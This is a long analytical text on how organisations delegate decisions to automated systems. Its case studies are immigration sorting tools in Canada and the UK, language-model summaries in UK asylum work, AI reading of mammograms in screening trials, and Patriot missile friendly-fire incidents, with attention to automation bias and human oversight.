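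Some of this was an improvement, since a student's grant no longer depended on whether an official saw them arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in similar agencies that found that the legal quality of decisions was much better when expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, fully supported them. Most errors occurred when the system covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. This looks like automation bias, a problem for agencies that present a computer's partial help as the safe option.

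### Canada's rule that only officers refuse

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) lets its systems approve some applications but not refuse any. In 2018 it began a pilot that sorted online visitor visa applications from China. IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* gives the rising volume of applications as the reason. The department also used the method for applications from India. It started with these two countries because so many applications came from them, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).

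Besides sorting applications, the system can approve eligibility for a visitor visa in routine cases. Eligible applicants meet the conditions for a visit, such as having enough money. Applicants must also be admissible, which means that nothing, such as a serious criminal record, bars them from the country. After the system approves eligibility, an officer checks admissibility and makes the final decision. If the system doesn't approve eligibility, an officer reviews the application, according to a June 2023 statement to Parliament on openparliament.ca.

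In January 2022 IRCC updated the models for China and India and added a third for all other countries, as IRCC's *Question Period Note* records. It has also automated parts of other programs, including those for spouses, work permits and refugees. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists what each system may do, and four examples show the range:

| Type of application | What the system may approve | What an officer does |
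|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa from outside Canada | Eligibility, in routine cases | Checks admissibility and makes the final decision |
| Private sponsorship of a refugee | The sponsor's part, in routine cases | Assesses the refugee and makes the final decision |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine | The whole application, in some cases | Decides the other cases |
| Electronic travel authorization | The whole application, in some cases | Decides the other cases |

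The systems with the most authority are among the simplest. Those that can give final approval use only rules written by officers, while the system for visitor visas also uses statistical analysis and can approve only eligibility. More advanced technology therefore doesn't explain why Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) delegated more in some programs than others. Lower stakes may explain it better, since an electronic travel authorization is a light check on travelers who don't need a visa.

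Reserving refusals for officers protects applicants from the most harmful kind of automated error. But the system may still influence refusals, even though it never recommends one, because an officer who knows that it approves routine applications may be more suspicious of those it leaves for review.

### Whether Canada's assessments slowed anything

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or recommend decisions about people. Officials answer a questionnaire, and their answers determine the system's impact level, from 1 to 4. Higher levels require stronger safeguards. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels 1 and 2, but a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4.

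IRCC's visitor visa system was assessed at level 2, according to IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question. IRCC chose to leave refusals to officers, although the Directive didn't require this at that level.

There is little sign that the assessments narrowed or delayed any use. The visitor visa pilot began before the Directive existed. IRCC published the assessment of the worldwide system on January 21, 2022, and three days later IRCC (2022) announced that it was extending the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. The peer review released with the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* dated from 2018, so it didn't cover everything in the Directive. An earlier privacy review was also light. When IRCC extended the system from China to India, it left the body of its privacy assessment unchanged because it saw no significant differences, according to its *Privacy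 Impact Assessment Summary* for India.

Some tools are exempt from assessment, including those that only assign applications to officers. The electronic travel authorization system is also exempt because it is older than the requirement, even though it can make final decisions. Still, the Directive may have had effects that outsiders don't see, because the published assessments can't show which projects officials dropped or narrowed before publishing anything.

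### Red, amber and green visas in the UK

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, handled about 2.9 million applications to enter the country in 2015/16. In 2015 it began using a "streaming tool", which put each application through a series of yes/no questions and rated it green, amber or red for risk. As the government's chief inspector of borders and immigration, Bolt (2017) examined the tool in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*. He quotes a business plan in which the Home Office expected the tool to support "transformation and cost-reduction", which suggests that demand came from management.

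Officers still made every decision, but the rating affected how long they could spend on it. The table shows the daily benchmarks for visit visas at the Croydon office, the time they allow in a working day of seven and a half hours, and the refusal rates in January and February 2017:

| Rating | Decisions expected per day | Minutes for each | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 6 | 3.6% |
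| Amber | 35 | 13 | 18.9% |
| Red | 25 | 18 | 51.4% |

In Istanbul, the average once reached 137 decisions per officer per day, or just over three minutes each.

The refusal rates may mean that the tool was good at spotting weak applications, or that officers followed its ratings. The Home Office could have separated these explanations by having some officers decide the same applications without seeing the rating. Bolt worried that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool", partly because of how managers checked the work. Managers had to review decisions to refuse a green application or approve a red one, but not decisions to approve a green one. Croydon had only five managers to review more than 3,600 such decisions in two months, so agreeing with the rating meant less work for both officers and managers.

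Under the old system, officers in Croydon approved nearly half of the red applications, so a manager's later recollection that "red was refuse and green was issue" is an exaggeration.

### A legal challenge and its replacement

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, challenged the UK government's immigration "streaming tool" in court. The tool used nationality as a risk factor. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020), the two groups argued that the tool was irrational, discriminated by race and contained feedback loops.

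Such a loop can arise even if two nationalities are equally risky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 100 applications from each nationality have a serious problem. Officers spend 18 minutes on each application from the nationality rated red and find 8 of the 10 problems, but spend 6 minutes on each from the nationality rated green and find only 4. The records then show twice as many problems for the first nationality, which seems to justify its red rating.

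In August 2020 the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool before the case could be heard, according to Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, so no court ruled on whether the tool was lawful. The department told the BBC that it didn't accept the campaigners' description of the tool. The pandemic had made the tool much easier to give up, because few people were applying to travel. Senior managers later acknowledged that the timing had been convenient, according to *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023), a report by Bolt's successor.

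At first, staff replaced the tool with a manual check of four criteria: the applicant's past travel, the cost of the trip compared with their income, their employment and the length of their stay. An application that met at least three counted as "non-complex" and went to a junior officer. The rest went to a more senior one. In 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for extra scrutiny, this time relying on a minister's authorization under equality law. That November it automated part of the sorting again.

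The new system sorted applications more carefully than the old one. Most of its risk profiles combined nationality with several specific characteristics, and each had an equality assessment. Neal's inspectors read 100 applications and found no evidence in 81 that the sorting had influenced the decision. In the other 19, officers had written that they took the sorting into account, but said this was standard wording. Longer waits could still disadvantage applicants, as 48% of complex applications took more than 15 working days, compared with 7% of non-complex ones.

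The court challenge served as a check on sorting by nationality, but it delayed and reshaped the practice without ending it. In May 2023 the Home Office published new guidance, *Complexity Application Routing Solution* (2023), for a system it had until then called "interim". In 2025 it began routing applications for refugee family reunion in a similar way.

Staff also got around the new safeguards. One office kept a digital notebook that inspectors considered a set of unofficial risk profiles, some of which used protected characteristics without an equality assessment. Staff at one office also had to refer first-time travelers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and the inspectors couldn't establish a legal basis for this. Scrutiny that the official process restricted was displaced to local lists and habits within the same agency. In the official system, managers had also extended an age-based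 sorting rule worldwide while its equality assessment still covered only one application center.

### The European rule on automated decisions

The campaigners' case relied on discrimination and irrationality, but European data protection law also restricts automated decisions directly. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A government can therefore automate fines or grants if it passes a law that provides those safeguards.

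The word "solely" in Article 22 could leave a large gap. If any human involvement were enough, an agency could avoid the article by having an official press a button, as Dutch officials did in the early 1980s. The EU court's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores narrowed the gap by treating a score as the decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court was concerned that people would otherwise lose protection, since the bank that refused the loan might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

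The red visa rating probably would not have met this test. Officers refused about half of the red applications, far short of the "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA ruling. A rating can therefore affect many people's chances and still fall outside the rule. The judgment also came after Brexit, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organizations can now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin. Under the looser rule, a human might review a decision only after someone complains, much as in the Dutch grants agency after 1986. The change could make it easier to automate visit visa decisions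 that depend on income and past travel, but it would help less with asylum claims, which often depend on the applicant's religion, ethnicity or politics.

### Language models in asylum cases

Neither the streaming tool nor its replacement used AI, according to a minister's answer in the Home Office's *Visas* (2024). The department's newer tools for asylum cases do use it. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing led by the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, describes two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One summarizes transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the government's information about applicants' home countries and summarizes what it finds.

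The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on 2024 trials of two AI tools, one that summarises transcripts and one for search. Officers with the summaries spent 23 minutes less per case reviewing transcripts, a saving of 32%, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. The search tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Checks on a sample of cases found decisions of similar quality with and without the tools.

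The result on quality is weaker than it looks for the summaries, because specialists checked every one and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before officers saw them. The pilot can't show what happens when officers receive the bad summaries too. The estimated time savings are based on officers' own records and don't include the time specialists spent checking.

Home Office staff were moderately keen on the summaries and the search tool. In the surveys, 65% wanted to keep using the summaries and 54% the search tool. Only 26 people answered the survey about the summaries, and six of them (23%) weren't fully confident in the summaries. The Home Office made the search tool available in all its asylum decision units by July 2025 and rolled out the summaries in April 2026.

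Management had a strong reason to want faster decisions. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that the number of cases waiting for an initial decision fell from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to about 58,500 in October 2025. Inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the last year of that period reached the top two quality scores, against a target of 75%, while the Home Office's own figure was 62%. In a survey of decision-makers, 84% said senior managers put quantity before quality. The Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025. If it keeps doing so as the tools save time, officers will decide more cases but won't have more time to read each one.

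Government Transformation's *Second AI tool for asylum caseworkers to be rolled out this month* reports that the minister responsible, Alex Norris, said AI "does not make decisions on Asylum applications". The tools don't recommend granting or refusing asylum, so, unlike with SCHUFA, there is no score for a court to treat as the decision. A summary can still change the outcome. If it leaves out an applicant's second arrest, an officer who relies on it may see a contradiction when the applicant mentions two arrests elsewhere. Alsherif and Deen say that officers don't have to check the AI's output against the original material, although the Home Office says users of the search tool need to open the full policy document.

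Another court challenge is possible. Open Rights Group, which is campaigning to suspend the tools, published a legal opinion in March 2026 that they are probably unlawful. The opinion, which isn't a court ruling, raises questions of fairness, data protection and equality, according to EIN, an immigration law news service. Applicants may struggle to bring a case because, according to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office doesn't tell them when it uses AI or let them correct the summaries.

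As with the older systems, large caseloads give managers a reason to delegate to these tools, and officers may rely too heavily on a system that does only part of the work. But language models remove one obstacle to automation. Bovens and Zouridis thought computers were better suited to laws with an "if this, then that" structure than to laws that require officials to weigh competing interests. The Dutch agencies had to turn people's circumstances into standard categories before a computer could decide, whereas a language model can work directly from an interview in the applicant's own words.

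A language model's summary is also harder to check than a system based on written rules. If a traffic system sends out the wrong fines, its designers can look for the faulty rule and correct it, and reviewers doing an equality assessment can examine a written risk profile line by line. When a language model leaves a fact out of a summary, there is usually no written rule to inspect. Someone has to compare the summary with the transcript, which takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

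## Reading mammograms in breast cancer screening

A breast screening program eventually learns about many of its mistakes, because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening. Researchers can therefore measure how well AI reads mammograms (breast X-rays) far better than how well it evaluates job applications or asylum claims. Some health authorities won't let AI do more of the reading until they have seen such measurements.

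### Two doctors for every image

In most organized European programs, two radiologists (doctors who specialize in medical images) read each mammogram. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains that if either sees something suspicious, a discussion or a third reader usually settles whether to call the woman back for tests. The second radiologist catches some cancers that the first one missed, but doubles the work. Fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer, so the two doctors spend most of their time on mammograms that both judge to be normal.

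Many countries don't have enough radiologists to read screening mammograms. The UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, compared with an EU average of 12.7, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*. Denmark has 15.8, yet Copenhagen has used AI in routine screening since 2021, while the UK is still testing it. These figures cover all radiologists, and breast specialists are scarce in Denmark too. Still, the size of the shortage doesn't seem to determine how much a country delegates to AI.

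### Who wanted an AI reader

In Denmark, much of the demand came from management. The Danish Health Authority recommended replacing the first of the two radiologists with AI if this proved efficient, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. The University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* reports that the head of Copenhagen's program also cited the shortage of breast radiologists. The UK government is paying about £11 million for the main trial there, according to Clinical Services Journal's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*.

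Sellers have also been active. UICC's *How artificial intelligence is reshaping breast cancer screening* (2026) describes how DeepHealth approached Janet Storella, an American radiologist, to test its system. She had found the computer aids of the late 1990s distracting. DeepHealth belongs to RadNet, the largest provider of outpatient imaging in the United States. Because the seller's parent company is also a potential customer, it is hard to separate the vendor's sales effort from management demand in this case.

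The best evidence of staff demand comes from PRAIM, a German study in which radiologists chose whether to use AI for each examination. The published counts imply that they used AI for about 40% of their readings. Many radiologists wanted it mainly for the easy part of their job.

### MASAI: a randomized trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading in 2021 and 2022. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist read it (1 to 9) or two did (10). The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who still decided which women to call back.

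*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the number of cancers found at screening. The other results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in January 2026:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
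| **Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| **Interval cancers, per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught)** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared)** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. A fall in interval cancers is better evidence of benefit than a rise in cancers found at screening, because a cancer that causes symptoms within two years is rarely harmless. Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, and treating them does harm. Detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis.

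The researchers decided in advance to accept AI if the rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% higher than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the trial showed that AI support wasn't much worse than double reading, but not that it was better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates this result by reporting that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

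The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even harmless ones. The result is more convincing because the gain appeared for invasive cancers and not for "in situ" ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

### PRAIM: when radiologists choose

PRAIM was much larger, with 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 German screening sites, but the women were not randomly assigned. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes two functions of the AI. The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, and it showed a "safety net" warning if a radiologist cleared an examination that it had rated highly suspicious. An examination went into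 the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI software.

During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest. Some of their reasons were practical. For example, the AI software at first had no synchronized zoom, which helps with difficult images.

This habit can badly distort a comparison. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms, and the AI tags 6,000 as normal, none of whom has cancer. Among the other 4,000, 60 have cancer. Radiologists use AI for 4,000 of the examinations tagged normal and 1,000 of the others, and ordinary software for the remaining 5,000. Even if AI makes no difference to detection, the AI group will have 15 cancers (3 per 1,000) and the control group 45 (9 per 1,000), so AI will appear to make detection much worse.

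The real imbalance was milder, and Eisemann and colleagues corrected for it. They used each examination's pair of radiologists and its tag to estimate how likely it was to be read with AI, then gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have been in either group. Before the correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 6.0. Afterwards the figures were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6%, so more than half of the reported benefit depends on the correction. The correction passed several checks, but such corrections cannot account for unrecorded reasons for switching.

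About 60% of the extra cancers detected (one per 1,000) were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a bigger worry here than in MASAI. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which sells the system, and the paper calls for "widespread adoption".

### From one reader fewer to none

Copenhagen's screening program began using AI on November 18, 2021, without waiting for either study. It let one radiologist read alone if the AI's score was 5 or lower. On May 3, 2022, it delegated more to the AI by raising the cut-off to 7, according to *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*. The program's researchers had supported the method with a simulation on 114,421 past screenings, in which the AI alone caught 69.7% of cancers and a radiologist caught 70.8%, according to slides by the program's head, Vejborg (2026).

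After Copenhagen introduced AI, about two-thirds of the examinations were read by only one radiologist, the workload fell by a third, and the share of women found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, according to RSNA's *AI Detects More Breast Cancers with Fewer False Positives*. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Copenhagen still uses AI, now in a newer version.

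The ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm tested AI as a full replacement for the second reader. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250 in the same group of women, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. Gommers and colleagues think Sweden's evidence is now good enough to consider AI for clinical practice, though Healthcare in Europe reported in January 2026 that legal clarity was still needed.

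The remaining step is to let AI clear normal images without a radiologist. In 2019, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* estimated that this could nearly halve radiologists' reading but would miss 7% of cancers. In PRAIM, the AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal, and these contained under 2% of all cancers found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if all of them had been cleared unread, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading. The two datasets differ, but AI has probably improved a lot at this task. That hasn't been enough to bring about the remaining step, and a radiologist still read every image in MASAI, PRAIM and Copenhagen's program.

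In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader for AI to replace. There is also no national program that decides for all clinics, so each clinic can choose whether to buy a product once the Food and Drug Administration allows it onto the market.

### The British committee and the EDITH trial

The UK National Screening Committee advises on major changes to screening programs. The *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021), since replaced, set out the evidence the committee wanted. Accuracy on old images wasn't enough if the AI would work alongside radiologists, because people behave differently in tests. The committee preferred trials that randomly assigned women to AI or to double reading. If the AI found different kinds of cancer, researchers also had to track interval cancers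 or the women's later health. Routine software updates didn't need new approval.

In September 2021, the UK National Screening Committee's *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* reported that no AI system had matched two expert readers and that no study had measured the effect of AI in practice. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who led the review behind this conclusion, now helps lead the trial meant to provide the missing evidence.

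The trial, EDITH, started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, according to 张's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. It aims to include 660,000 women at about 30 centers. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's public registration, describes three groups. One gets standard double reading, in another AI replaces the second reader, and in the third AI decides whether one or two people read the image, much as in MASAI. At least one person reads every image, and at least two people make the final decision about cancer.

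Two findings give reason to repeat the work in Britain. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's system on live cases at 12 NHS sites, they had to reset its threshold because the cases differed from those in earlier tests. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* reports that an evaluation in Derby found more recalls and more missed cancers with AI.

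### What the delay costs

EDITH plans to enroll women until November 2028 and to follow interval cancers for more than three years after that. If the committee waits for EDITH's results, a decision is unlikely before 2029 and might not come until 2032. That would be seven to ten years after Copenhagen started, or three to six years after MASAI's final results. The second comparison is fairer because nobody had trial evidence in 2021. The committee is also not responsible for all of the delay. In early 2025 the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that testing would start that April, but it started 19 months late.

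The UK screens about 2.1 million women a year, so if AI finds one more cancer per 1,000 women, each year of delay in using it means screening misses about 2,100 cancers that it could have found. Some women would be worse off because of the delay, though it would cause fewer than 2,100 deaths, because some of these cancers are harmless and doctors would find many of the others later, while they could still treat them.

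AI may save less of radiologists' time than it seems. Double reading of 2.1 million examinations takes 4.2 million readings, so a 44% cut would save about 1.8 million. At 39 seconds each, the average in PRAIM for examinations tagged normal, that is about 20,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly a dozen full-time doctors. British readers may be slower, but the estimate fits the Royal College of Radiologists' view, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, that AI won't remove the need to hire more radiologists.

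### Less careful or less skilled readers

To limit automation bias, PRAIM showed the safety-net warning only after the radiologist had made a decision. Radiologists rejected about half of the warnings they saw, so they weren't simply following the software. The "normal" tag is more worrying because radiologists saw it before deciding. Among examinations tagged normal, they found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the control group, so the tag may have made them less watchful. But these rates come from only 45 cancers, and a radiologist who noticed something odd might have switched software, which could have moved a cancer into the control group.

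A laboratory experiment found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. If AI replaces the second reader, the first reader should decide before seeing the AI's answer.

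Loss of skill is a separate risk, because it would appear only when the AI was absent or wrong. The best-known evidence comes from bowel screening, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who look for growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

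Neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested whether radiologists read worse without AI after getting used to it. A screening program could also lose skill if it trains fewer readers. The 2021 British guidance warned that AI might have an "irrevocable impact" on the health service's capacity to do this work, and advised proving that a system kept working before moving staff to other jobs.

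## The Patriot air defence system

Since 1984, the US Army has used Patriot, which the defense company Raytheon builds, to shoot down aircraft and missiles. The crew of a Patriot battery may have less than a minute to decide whether an object on the radar is an enemy missile or a friendly plane, whereas a radiologist who disagrees with an AI can look at the mammogram again or ask a colleague. Patriot is much older than the AI in Project Maven, the US military's targeting software, and it classifies targets by criteria that people programmed into it. But the Army had to decide how much to delegate to it long before most civilian organizations faced that question.

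### Two ways to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in a van. The computer classifies each object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and so threatens the battery. According to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, the computer uses the object's speed, path and altitude to do this. It also uses the object's reply to an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

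In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode is like the claims system that decides subject to a veto, except that the operator has seconds to object instead of a day. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, complains in *Patriot Wars* that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence what the system does.

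### Planning for mass raids

Military planners pushed to automate air defence because they feared large, fast attacks. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, trace this push to the 1950s, when long-range bombers threatened to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Older defences used guns to put up a "curtain of steel", but missiles cost too much to use that way. One or two missiles had to be assigned to each attacker, and computers could do this faster than people. Patriot went further by building some of the decision-making into the weapon itself, so that its operators could handle more targets.

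An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the US Army deployed briefly in the 1970s to defend against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to operate at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when a mistaken launch would have been a minor worry. Patriot covers lower airspace, which it often shares with friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, Patriot included the automatic mode because the logic was already available and might be useful in some Cold War situations.

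This history gives no sign that crews asked for the automatic mode. The demand came from management, since some people in the Army wanted to make it the normal way to operate, and Raytheon supplied it. The soldiers had little influence even over the controls. Hawley tested an early version of them with users and found them so sensitive that an insect landing on them could have changed the settings, but the Army had already paid for them and put them into service anyway. The case counts against the claim that staff drive delegation, though it fits the broader claim that users do, if "users" includes the Army's planners.

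When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it initially told units not to use automatic mode. Hawley's early studies had supported this guidance because the software couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

### What the Army learned from the Gulf War

That restraint ended in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Crews switched to automatic mode because intercepting a ballistic missile happens too fast and is too complicated for a person to control each step. They had a sound reason to delegate that was unrelated to trust.

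The Army came home very pleased with Patriot and began to trust it. There were anecdotal reports that it had nearly fired on friendly aircraft, but it hadn't hit any. Hawley writes that the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992 he warned against relying on automatic mode, but "got nowhere".

This looks like trust creep across a whole organization, and the record behind it was doubtful. The military and Raytheon claimed success rates of up to 80% in 1991, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but Congress's auditors later found that Patriot had intercepted no more than 4 of 47 Scuds. Later tests also showed that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that developers hadn't fully fixed this problem and that the Army hadn't included it in operators' training.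 (MANPRINT is the Army's program for taking soldiers' abilities into account when it develops equipment.)

### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the second jet's accident.

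A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. A symbol on the screen showed the Tornado as a missile coming straight at the crew. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

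Several other things had gone wrong:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the airmen didn't know about.
- The battery could have checked a second type of IFF signal, which all coalition aircraft used, but it didn't have the codes.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio, and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

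The British investigators thought the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds, possibly because they counted from different moments. The investigators also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. They were too new to have grown complacent from years of watching Patriot succeed, so most of their trust probably came from their training, although the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. Trust creep had changed what the Army taught new crews.

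The crew followed the rules. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US investigation found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and hadn't been negligent. A Patriot battery commander told FlightGlobal that crews could not fire on an unidentified aircraft in a flight corridor, even if its IFF wasn't working, but this rule didn't help the Tornado because the computer had classified it as a missile.

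### The Navy F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before it fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This check failed on April 2.

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier that day. In his last email home he had named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes the official findings, and Hawley explains how the launch happened. Together they give this sequence:

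1. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command center, which also labeled the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the fighting, reported a missile too and concluded that it was the target. The operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident".
3. The officer directing the battle at the command center gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare to fire.
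4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired without a further order. The officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.
5. There was no Iraqi missile. When a Patriot interceptor of the newest type nears its target, it switches on its own seeker. The seeker found White's plane, and he was killed.

Both batteries may have reported the false missile track for the same reason. Hawley attributes the track to interference between radars. When Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their signals could create a track for a missile that didn't exist. If that interference caused both reports, the second was no evidence that the missile was real. Agreement between the batteries would have been strong evidence if their errors were independent. In that case, if each wrongly reported a missile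 once in 1,000 observations, both would be wrong about the same thing only once in a million.

According to the official summary quoted by NBC News, soldiers had violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status". An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because the officer hadn't stopped the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. US Central Command, which ran the war, decided against any disciplinary action.

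### Two of eleven

Hawley counts 11 targets that American Patriot units fired on during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) were friendly aircraft. Some counts of friendly-fire incidents are higher because they include a third, in which an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked onto the plane.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged the missile defense a "substantial success", since none of the nine Iraqi missiles caused casualties or damage. It also noted that coalition aircraft had made 41,000 flights, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, a very rare error is enough to produce the result of 2003. If a system mistakes 1 flight in 20,000 for a missile, it will report about two false missiles in 41,000 flights, and if it also detects all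 nine real ones, about 2 of its 11 alarms will be false.

The crew needed to know how often a missile alarm was false, which depends on how many friendly planes are in the air. A crew that knew only that the computer was right about 99.99% of flights might still reasonably trust it.

The board found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board also criticized the military's IFF equipment, which had performed poorly in exercises for years, and the weak links between Patriot and other radars. It recommended giving operators more control.

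### A crew that can't overrule the machine

In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defense center, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the accidents had happened. He wanted to know how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour.

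Hawley concluded that the Army's culture had encouraged "unwarranted trust in automation" and that its training had made the problem worse. Crews practiced fixed drills until they could perform them smoothly, and the Army took this as proof that they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own investigators called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

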